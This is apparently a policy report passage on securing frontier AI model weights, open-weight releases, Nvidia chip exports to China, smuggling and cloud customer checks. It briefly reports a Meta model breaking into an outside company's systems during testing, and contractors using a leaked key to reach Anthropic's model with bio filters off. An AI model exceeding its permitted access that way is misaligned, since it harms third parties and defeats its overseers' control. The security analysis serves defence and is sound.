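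For now the administration is relying more on auditors that the companies choose. Each signatory of the White House Accord has agreed to hire one by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asks what role government testing plays if companies are also encouraged to hire their own evaluators. CAISI could make good use of its small staff by checking a sample of the auditors' work, but it would need the right to see the same models and records.

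## Who can keep model weights from being stolen or released too soon

Testing a dangerous model does little good if somebody then steals the weights, or if the developer publishes them before defenders are ready. In early 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and somebody posted a copy online within about a week. A year later, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had supplied. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts these as one certain and one arguable case of a leading model leaking permanently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless found no publicly confirmed theft of weights, probably because both models had gone to people who were allowed to have them.

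### What guarding weights involves

Developers can't guard model weights if they don't know where all the copies are, so the basic measure is to keep few copies, on a small number of monitored servers. But the security researcher Lisa Thiergart mentioned in *Security*, a talk for FAR.AI, that developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops. RAND also wants fewer people to have access. Some of the experts it interviewed would cut the number to the low tens, while others thought that unnecessary or impossible. Most employees never need the weights themselves, because they can use the model through an interface that doesn't let them copy it.

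Developers can separate duties among the people who have access to the weights. Under a two-person rule, no employee can move the weights alone, so a thief has to recruit or deceive two people. Developers can also vet staff and monitor how they use the weights.

A developer can encrypt weights in storage, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing decrypts them only inside a protected part of the hardware, so an intruder who controls the rest of the server sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported this approach as the next step, although it was not ready for commercial use in mid-2024.

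A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a developer can also slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves a site. At a research site that can send out 1 million bits a second, a 2-terabyte file (16 trillion bits) would take 185 days to transfer. At 32 bits per token, the same connection could carry about 31,000 tokens a second, which is plenty for a research team. But serving a million customers 50 tokens a second each requires 1.6 billion bits a second, and at that rate a thief could transfer the file in under three hours.

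A company can divide the traffic among many servers, each with its own limit, and look for output that isn't ordinary text. But the limits give less protection as the number of customers grows, so selling access on a large scale makes a company's weights harder to guard. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

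### RAND's five levels

In the same 2024 report, RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights and defined five security levels based on the type of attacker each should stop. Every level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, multifactor log-ins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
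| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant interfaces, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, output limits built into hardware, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

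The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best-resourced states. RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

The levels have since become the common scale. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect weights against insiders, including the chief executive, and refers to SL4. Companies' current security is lower. In May 2025 Anthropic described measures against non-state attackers, including two-party authorisation and limits on outgoing data. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in its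 August 2026 risk report that its security would not stop sophisticated insiders or advanced state hackers, and maintained that no leading developer had reached the necessary level.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. It cited two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", according to Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*.

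RAND offered the levels as guidance, so no inspector certifies these ratings. In a separate study of security rules for nuclear, chemical and health-care companies, RAND concluded that written requirements also need verification, enforcement and a capable institution. Public information about the security of model weights comes mostly from developers' accounts and press reports.

SL3 seems achievable for companies this rich. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks it into 262 specific controls that a developer could introduce within 6 to 12 months. In 2024, RAND said developers could carry out the measures it considered most urgent within a year. If the Financial Times is right, the two companies have bought too little security, as the security-spending model predicts for a firm that bears only part of the loss. This criticism is weaker above SL3, because some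 of the technology needed there does not exist yet.

### What companies have lost

The clearest proven theft from a leading AI company involved know-how. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had taken thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while secretly working with Chinese companies. A limit on outgoing data designed to stop transfers of terabytes would not have caught those pages. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can learn some valuable insights from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

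OpenAI was also breached in early 2023, when a hacker entered an internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff, but the public learned of the breach from The New York Times more than a year later.

Outsiders can also misuse a restricted model without taking its weights. In April 2026 a tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the key worked for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day, and nobody took the weights. But Anthropic was withholding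 Mythos Preview from general sale through staged access, and its security failed to prevent this unauthorised use.

Rivals can also train their own models on a model's answers. Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese company Alibaba, says that people linked to Alibaba had 151 million interactions with Claude between May and July 2026 to improve Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Qubit's *Anthropic* (2026).

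American officials have made a similar accusation against Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3. But Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* cautions that nobody knows how much of Kimi K3's ability came from copying and how much from Moonshot's own skill. Any holder, including a state-owned one, risks this kind of copying when it sells access to a model.

### What governments have lost

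In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had taken background-check files on about 21.5 million people. The files included details such as debts, drug use, relatives and foreign contacts. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. US officials blamed China. A foreign intelligence service can use such records for years to find people to recruit or blackmail, and the victims can't change their fingerprints.

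The breach resulted partly from ordinary neglect. The agency's inspector general had warned about its security for years, and the intruders got in with a contractor's log-in. A wider requirement for multifactor log-ins, which RAND puts at SL1, might have stopped them. If the government vetted AI companies' staff, it would create more such files.

The National Security Agency lost hacking tools it had developed in secret, which are closer to model weights. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing them in August 2016. One tool, published in April 2017, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

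In May 2017 hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea used the tool in WannaCry, an attack that locked victims' files and demanded payment. According to RAND, it reached 200,000 computers in 150 countries. British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. In June Russian military hackers used the tool in NotPetya, which destroyed data and, by RAND's figures, cost more than $10 billion. Nobody has publicly established how the tools left the agency. The CIA also lost a collection of hacking tools, and in 2022 a jury convicted one of its former programmers of leaking them.

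These cases don't prove that governments are worse than companies at keeping secrets, because governments have had valuable secrets for much longer and the most capable spies target them first. Companies may also have had thefts they never noticed or disclosed. But the NSA and the CIA had secure buildings, vetted staff and criminal penalties for leaks, and still lost tools designed to do harm. A leak of model weights could be harder to repair than the NSA's leak, because a patch can fix one flaw in Windows, but thieves could keep using a stolen model to look for others.

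### Whether classified facilities would close the gap

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give a first draft of what SL5 would require. They wrote it with help from security staff at AI companies, and assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. An AI developer would work on a network with no connection to the outside world. It would keep the weights in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building built to the rules for rooms holding US intelligence secrets. Physical limits would prevent the weights from being moved out quickly, even if every other defence failed. Nobody could enter the most sensitive areas alone.

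Private companies could construct such buildings themselves. Thiergart and colleagues are less sure that companies could vet staff well enough without government help, though they describe their five-tier vetting system as the strongest practical private imitation of government clearances. Rosen also thinks companies need classified information about threats. A classified site would therefore probably improve on a company's own defences against hackers and foreign agents, but it would do less to stop a trusted employee from leaking, as the CIA found.

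The draft's rules could slow developers considerably. Developers now train some models across several data centres that constantly exchange data. Under the draft, they would have to use encrypted disks for any transfer above an enclave's limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that sites might exchange updates once a day for some kinds of training, but they admit that training across distant sites might become infeasible. Programmers would also have to test and sign all code before it ran near the weights.

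An isolated model also cannot serve millions of customers over the internet. RAND exempted models in commercial use from complete isolation and called for more research on how to protect them. A developer could sell weaker models and isolate the one it uses for its own research. Thiergart and colleagues expect internal research to become more valuable than sales, which would reduce the revenue lost to isolation. But isolation would then slow the company's most valuable work, and a company with a close rival would have a strong reason to delay it.

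Their task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal. Such a programme seems a sensible use of public money even if companies keep their weights, because buildings and secure chips take years to develop and no company gains much by being first.

### Four ways to hold the weights

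Developers now hold their own weights. This keeps the file with the people who use it and avoids extra copies, but one organisation makes every decision about it. Anthropic's two-party authorisation guards against a rogue employee, but both people work for the same company, so it is weaker protection against an order from the company's leadership.

A government agency could hold the weights instead. But unless it also took over the developer's know-how and any copies saved during training, thieves could target both the agency and the developer.

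With escrow, an independent company stores a copy of software or model weights and hands it over only under agreed conditions. Software customers already use escrow in case a supplier goes bankrupt. For model weights, escrow could preserve evidence after an accident or let a regulator secure a failed company's model. The escrow company could hold only the decryption key and leave the encrypted weights where they were, so that stealing just one would be useless.

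A split key divides this power further. The developer encrypts the weights and cuts the key into shares, so that no holder can unlock them alone. In one method, the key is a number K. A secure device picks a random number a and gives three holders the values of

f(x) = K + ax

at x = 1, 2 and 3, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Two points fix a straight line, so any two holders can work out K. If K is 37, a is 20 and the prime is 101, the shares are 57, 77 and 97. The holders of 57 and 97 can see that the line rises by 20 at each step, so it must start at 37. Someone who has only the 57 learns nothing, because a line through that point could start at any number.

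Suppose each holder has a 2% chance of losing its share to a thief and a 1% chance of destroying it by accident, and these events are independent.

| Who must agree | Chance that a thief gets the key | Chance that nobody can open the file |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 2% | 1% |
| Both of two holders | 0.04% | 2% |
| Any two of three | 0.12% | 0.03% |

The figures cover only the locked file, and they would be worse if all the holders used the same security contractor.

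For example, a developer might have a model that is very good at finding software flaws. The developer, a government agency and an escrow company each hold one share of the key to the encrypted weights file, and any two shares can unlock it. To put a copy in a foreign bank's data centre, the developer sends the other holders the file's digital fingerprint, details of the bank's hardware and an outside evaluator's signed test results for that exact file. If two holders approve, protected chips at the bank combine the shares and decrypt the weights internally, so no person sees the key.

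Suppose the agency refuses because power companies need three more months to patch their systems. If the escrow company's contract obliges it to approve any model that has passed its tests, the developer and the escrow company can go ahead without the agency's approval. The same rule can work against the developer. If the agency wants the model for an operation that the developer opposes, it can try to force the escrow company to cooperate. If it succeeds, the two can overrule the developer.

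If the system instead required both the developer and the agency to unlock the weights, either could veto a release. The agency could hold up a useful model for months by not answering, so the law would need a deadline and a quick court appeal. If the agency missed the deadline, the weights should stay locked while the court decided, because a leak, unlike a delayed sale, can't be put right later.

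How well a split key protects weights depends on the hardware around it. Training produces weights on the developer's own machines, so the developer could keep an unlocked copy unless the arrangement began during training. The chips must also block unapproved code, or the bank could copy the weights after the first approval. Thiergart and colleagues find that commercial AI chips still fall short of what SL5 needs. For now, a split key would be much better at controlling the shipment of copies than at controlling what the developer does with the model on its own servers.

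### Why companies give weights away

Once a developer publishes the weights, controlling who holds the keys no longer protects them. Yet giving away an expensive model can make business sense. A company with the third or fourth best model may earn little by selling access to it, whereas a free model attracts users and pushes down the leaders' prices. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes its price towards the cost of the computing. This hurts companies that depend on selling access to models, but benefits cloud companies and chip makers.

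Customers also gain. Airbnb, Uber and Coinbase have confirmed that they use Chinese open-weight models, which cost 60% to 90% less to run than American alternatives, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn't invited*. In the year to February 2026, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, against 36.5% for American ones. These commercial gains don't depend on whether the model is safe to release, and most of the harm from misuse falls on people other than the developers and their customers.

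A developer that publishes weights cannot recall them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that a licence is hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. Users can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it.

Nvidia and Microsoft, which both favour open models, likewise admit in a joint paper that a provider's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable" once others hold the weights, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). Someone may also tamper with a copy and pass it on, so the companies advise users to check a cryptographic signature to confirm that the file is the one the developer published.

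### When to release, and who should decide

In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the signatories accepted that open models carry "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had just provided a good example of this need when it turned to a Chinese open model after American models refused to help. Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, did not sign. Each side's position suits its business, so its conviction is weak evidence that it is right.

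Hugging Face's experience is a better argument for giving access to defenders than to everyone. A verified security team could have used a closed model with fewer restrictions if the team had gotten approval in time. But a defender under attack may not be able to wait for approval, and it can run an open model on its own servers without any.

American developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Manhattan Institute proposes granting this exemption on the condition that any developer using it releases capable open models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation. These models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without threatening the developers' intellectual property. The Manhattan Institute thinks this is possible but admits that the range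 of models that meet all three requirements is narrow.

The independent test is the best part of the plan. A release schedule would help users plan, but it would also put pressure on the evaluator as each date approached. A failed test must therefore cancel the release without ending the developer's legal exemption. Otherwise the developer would have to choose between publishing a dangerous model and losing that exemption. Passing the test is also less reassuring for a published model than for a closed one, because users may later find ways to make it more dangerous and the developer cannot withdraw it.

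Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered approach in which a developer would release a model openly only if it had credible evidence that others could manage the risks, and would restrict or withhold a more dangerous one. In a middle tier, the developer might give the weights to selected researchers or customers. This is useful for research, but LLaMA and the Mistral model both leaked after being shared this way. Letting researchers study a model on the developer's servers would be safer than sending them the weights.

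In the United States, the government's voluntary review of powerful models apparently excludes open-weight ones. MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an outside company's systems during testing, yet Meta could avoid the review for its successor by publishing the successor's weights. MacCarthy opposes a general ban on open models but would outlaw any that failed their assessment, enforcing this through Hugging Face and the cloud companies.

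Critics reply that copies spread around the world in minutes. Even so, legal takedown requests are more effective for large models because these usually run in commercial data centres, as the US telecommunications agency NTIA points out. A takedown would therefore deter most businesses and casual users, but a determined group with its own chips could keep its copy.

American restraint would also give defenders limited time to prepare. The Manhattan Institute cites UK AISI's finding that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Unless Chinese developers also delay, defenders have about that long. If a model can find software flaws, even four months to patch them would be valuable. MacCarthy wants the United States to seek China's cooperation and to make access to the American market depend on passing the safety review.

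### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

Nvidia confirmed on 3 September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and promised to leave the site open. Whoever owns the site can decide which models it hosts, whether users must identify themselves before downloading and how fast it removes a dangerous file. The owner cannot control copies people have already downloaded.

Nvidia has more money than Hugging Face to spend on security, which is useful after the July break-in. It could require signatures on every model and hold back the largest new releases until someone had tested them. But Nvidia sells the chips that many open models run on, so a popular model can earn Nvidia money even if its developer gives it away. A long delay or a takedown would reduce those sales. Nvidia also helped lead the campaign that, according to MacCarthy, contributed to open models being excluded from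 the government's review.

Nvidia could also hurt competition by promoting models that work best on its own chips, and developers might not notice a small change in search rankings. A promise to stay open does not prevent this, or settle how Nvidia would handle a model that should be removed. A public removal rule applied by an independent evaluator would be better than letting Nvidia decide case by case, because Nvidia would have less chance to protect a model that was helping to sell its chips.

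## Whether chip makers and cloud companies can police their customers

Nvidia's main business is selling AI chips, but governments expect it to turn some buyers away. Compute should be the easiest of the three assets to control this way, since so few companies make the best chips. Belfield points out that each dual-use item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

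But those few companies earn more when they sell more chips. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in its third quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, and $107.6 billion of that came from data centres. It may lose a sale if it refuses a buyer. This conflict of interest is milder than usual at the moment because chips are scarce, so another customer will buy whatever Nvidia withholds. It will get worse if supply catches up with demand.

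### Nvidia's sales to China

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia obeyed the rules but defeated much of their purpose by selling chips designed to fall just below the performance limits, first the H800 and then the H20. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, most of them these two models, according to Epoch AI. Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips that year.

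The US government required a licence to sell Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then relented in July. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from AI chip sales in China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. China then restricted H20 imports, so there was little revenue to share.

In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales to China of the H200, a much stronger chip. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia shipped to American customers for domestic use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government would collect a 25% tariff as they passed through. The government probably required the chips to pass through the United States because the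 US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

Far fewer chips arrived than the rule allowed. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit up to a million. The US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing withheld its own permission for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald 2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by early November.

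Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in its third quarter. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped these shipments and gave no reason. It has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### Would sales keep China dependent?

Huang argues that keeping American chip makers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. He reasons that if Chinese developers keep building their software around Nvidia's chips, Huawei will have fewer customers and the United States will keep its influence. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, likewise said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

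Tang and Tran (2026) reply in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the sales help Chinese companies train frontier models now without changing China's drive to make its own chips. Beijing has since left 600,000 foreign chips in Hong Kong to protect its own manufacturers, which supports their argument that the drive will continue. It won't let those manufacturers fail just because Nvidia's chips are available.

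Huawei also can't fill the gap soon. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, and 4 million in 2027. Even then, its output would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power to 2%. Nvidia could fairly answer that this covers only a few years and that dependence on its chips matters over a longer period. But the United States would have to accept a certain harm now for an uncertain benefit that China is working to prevent.

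Direct sales to China were only about 2% of Nvidia's third-quarter revenue. Chinese customers who rent Nvidia chips in other countries matter far more to the company. After the US government restricted such rentals in November, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that Nvidia could lose $44 billion to $62 billion of data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That loss would be roughly five or six times Nvidia's annualised direct sales to China. Colette Kress, who was then running Nvidia, replied that its order backlog was long enough to prevent any loss of revenue.

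### The government's share

When a government takes a share of chip sales, the officials who decide on licences also affect how much it earns. If the 25% tariff applied to all of the $2.4 billion, it raised about $600 million in the quarter. The same tariff on a million H200s, at an assumed price of $25,000 each, would raise $6.25 billion.

This conflict is much weaker than Nvidia's. The money goes to the Treasury, not the licensing office, and $6.25 billion is a tiny part of federal revenue. The November rental rule also suggests that money did not dominate the decision, since it restricted a trade worth tens of billions of dollars to an American company. The precedent is more worrying than the amount, because once a government has set a price for an exception to a security rule, other companies and countries can reasonably ask to pay for one too.

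### How many chips reach China illegally

Smuggled chips don't appear in Nvidia's Chinese sales figures, because Nvidia sold them to buyers in other countries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most thorough public estimate, which is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure would be about a third of China's compute.

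Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips described as diverted or missing in indictments and news investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade. This gave an estimate of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each one handled (about 200 to 12,000 a year), which gave an estimate of 700,000.

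The export-side figure depends heavily on two cases, which account for about 250,000 of the H100-equivalents on the list. One involves Supermicro, an American server maker whose co-founder faces smuggling charges, and the other involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. No court had ruled on either. Prosecutors say $2.5 billion of Supermicro's servers went to a front company, but they identify only $510 million worth as having reached China. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Nvidia says it eventually located substantially all of Megaspeed's chips.

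The count of Chinese dealers doesn't rely on either case, though, and gives a higher number. Customs records are another check. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Honest differences in record-keeping might explain part of the gap.

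The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* converts this to 1.5 million or more chips, depending on the chip model, but SemiAnalysis has not published its method. The true figure is very likely at least 200,000 H100-equivalents, but a much more exact estimate would be hard to defend.

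### What the sellers could have noticed

Detecting many of the alleged schemes required no special technology. Grunewald points out that in most of them, a little-known company ordered far more chips than it had any clear use for. In the Supermicro case, a Bangkok firm called OBON reportedly received about $2.5 billion of servers, which would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts.

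Sellers inspect some customers. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips Megaspeed had reportedly imported. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants fooled auditors by showing them substitute servers and moving identification labels.

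Nvidia was checking a customer that had bought at least $4.6 billion of its hardware. It had the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors, and it also had sales to protect. A company should not be the main inspector of its own best customers.

### Location checks on chips

A location check would let someone other than the seller confirm roughly where a chip is. In the leading design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes t milliseconds for the round trip puts the chip at a distance of

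d ≤ 100t kilometres

If a server in Singapore gets an answer from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes this method as much harder to fake than GPS.

Someone who extracted the secret key could still evade the system by answering from Singapore while the chip worked in China. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip from the internet, leaving an investigator to find out whether it had been stolen or had broken down. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University, therefore recommends physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. It concludes that the system is affordable and useful for generating leads, but warns that the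 system's shortcomings have received too little attention. It also recommends that a certified third party run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

Tech Policy Press published a different objection, that a chip's location means little unless you also know who uses it. A chip in Singapore may serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is true, and it is a reason to check cloud customers in addition to tracking chips.

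In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the legislation, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. On 30 November it announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States must install its tracking software. The threat of a law seems to have helped Nvidia overcome whatever technical difficulties existed.

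That law, the Chip Security Act, would make the Commerce Department require a tracking or inventory mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The department could choose inspections instead of signals from the chip. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic" inspections, not surprise ones. A smuggler who knows the date can borrow servers for the day to show inspectors. That version also gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement.

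By 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The defence bill would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would restrict sales of chip-making equipment. The package has support from both parties, including Democrats Elizabeth Warren and Hakeem Jeffries and Republican Jim Banks. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the White House had helped draft the bills but had not endorsed them.

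Congress might not have been so willing without the Huang affair. A year earlier, Nvidia had led a successful campaign to remove a milder export measure from the defence bill. Banks says the company spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A Chinese company that can't buy a banned chip can rent one in Malaysia, which leaves the cloud company as the last business able to refuse it access. Such rentals were apparently lawful for years. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because nothing was shipped to the user.

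BIS changed this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), chips need a licence if they are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips. Chip sellers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, the seller must assume that a licence is required. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule covers middlemen who train models for Chinese companies.

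A limit of 750 chips is strict. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, and large training runs achieve perhaps 40% of that speed. At that rate, 750 chips would take more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ calculations, a common legal threshold for a frontier training run. The rule therefore restricts Chinese companies' ability to run models for their customers as well as to train them.

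The rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier asked Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority. The House has passed that bill. BIS now maintains that such rentals have been illegal since 2023, a position that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats with some ridicule. Cloud companies that followed the official advice have reason to think they were treated unfairly.

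These checks are based on where a customer comes from, but a check could instead cover what the customer is doing, whatever its nationality. President Biden's executive order of 2023 required American companies to report frontier training runs to the government, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield proposes that regulators also receive a risk assessment before each run, followed by regular anonymous data on how busy the largest data centres are.

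A cloud company could do much of this without reading its customers' data. It knows how many chips a customer has rented and for how long, and multiplying the two by the chips' peak speed gives an upper limit on the size of any training run. A customer using 100,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10²⁶ calculations in about a month. But a customer could hide a run by dividing it among several cloud companies, each of which would see only a part. A public body should therefore combine the companies' reports, since competitors shouldn't exchange customer lists.

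That body would also need to check whether the cloud companies were telling the truth. Belfield cites a proposal to send randomly chosen chips a puzzle that only an idle chip can solve in time. If a data centre secretly uses 5% of the chips it has declared idle, an inspector who tests 60 of the declared chips at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one busy chip, without learning what it was calculating.

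Customer checks are hardest when the cloud company has invested in the customer, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. If Google cut Anthropic off over a safety failure and Anthropic's shares fell by 10%, Google would lose more than $10 billion on its stake, as well as Anthropic's payments for computing. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia invests in neoclouds that buy its chips and guarantees some of their obligations. Kress said in November that this would continue, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). If a neocloud turned away its largest customer and then ran out of money, Nvidia could have to pay the obligations it had guaranteed.

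An investor might also use its influence to make a developer more careful, but neither Google nor Amazon has published a rule for when it would stop serving a developer on safety grounds. It would be safer to require cloud companies only to report large runs and unidentified customers, and to let a regulator with no financial stake in the developer decide whether to cut off a customer.

### Public computers

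A public computing centre has less reason than a cloud company to accept every customer, because it doesn't depend on rental income. Researchers usually have to explain their project before they get time on the machine, which is a stricter check than most cloud companies make. But public centres have less computing capacity. In the table, a Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, the ratio implied by Epoch AI's smuggling figures, and planned capacity is the figure its sponsors announced.

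| Site or programme | Who owns and operates it | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Target of 1.2 million Blackwells (Tom's Hardware) | About 3 million |
| Colossus 1 | SpaceXAI | 220,000 to 230,000 H100s and H200s (Tom's Hardware) | About 225,000 |
| Solstice, US Genesis Mission (planned) | Energy Department laboratory at Argonne, with Nvidia and Oracle | 100,000 Blackwells | About 250,000 |
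| One European AI gigafactory (planned) | Groups of companies with EU and national funding | About 100,000 advanced chips | 100,000 to 250,000 |
| Isambard-AI, UK | Publicly funded; the University of Bristol operates it | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s | About 5,400 |
| US National AI Research Resource | The National Science Foundation coordinates it; others own the machines | No large machine of its own | Borrowed |
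| CalCompute, California | A state consortium is designing it | None at the planning stage | None |

The National AI Research Resource, which began as a pilot in January 2024, gives researchers time on machines run by universities and the Energy Department, along with credits that companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft donate. This helps academics who cannot afford commercial prices, but the companies can stop donating.

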